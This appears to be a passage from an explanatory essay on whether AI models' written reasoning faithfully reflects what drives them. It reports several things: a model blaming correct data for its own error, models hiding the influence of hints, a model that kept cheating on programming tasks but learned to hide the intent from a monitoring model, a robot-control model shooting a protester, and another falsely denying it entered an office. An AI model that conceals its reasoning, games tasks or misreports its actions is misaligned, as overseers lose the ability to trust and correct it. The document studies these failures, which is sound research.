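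In the other example, a model had to work out a program from five inputs and their outputs. It calculated 10 where the supplied output was 20, and wrote that the outputs might contain an error. It then wrote a correct program, but checked it with arithmetic that the program does not perform. For one input, the written check gives 0, although the program returns 5. The supplied outputs came from Python, but if a person had provided them, the transcript would look like a model blaming a human for its own mistake. Anyone who read only the reasoning would also have concluded that the model rejected the data, although its final program reproduced them.

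Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models leave influences out of their written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model can therefore let a person's opinion decide its answer without mentioning it, so leaving out a person's advice doesn't show that the model treated the advice as noise.

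Written reasoning can still reveal behaviour that isn't evident from actions alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. The researchers then penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. If developers penalised contemptuous remarks about people in the same way, the remarks might disappear without any change in how the model treated people.

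Explanations that a model gives after acting deserve more caution because the model writes them knowing the outcome. According to *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet*, GPT-5.6 later described shooting the protester as a needless escalation and wrote that it should have continued with non-lethal options. It could therefore state the right standard when asked, but it had shot him in 70% of runs. Gemini 4 Neon defended shooting the attacker as the only morally justifiable action, although it had not tried all its other options.

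Sometimes the later account is false. In one situation that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested, the robot enters a private office. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having gone in, although it knew or suspected that it had.
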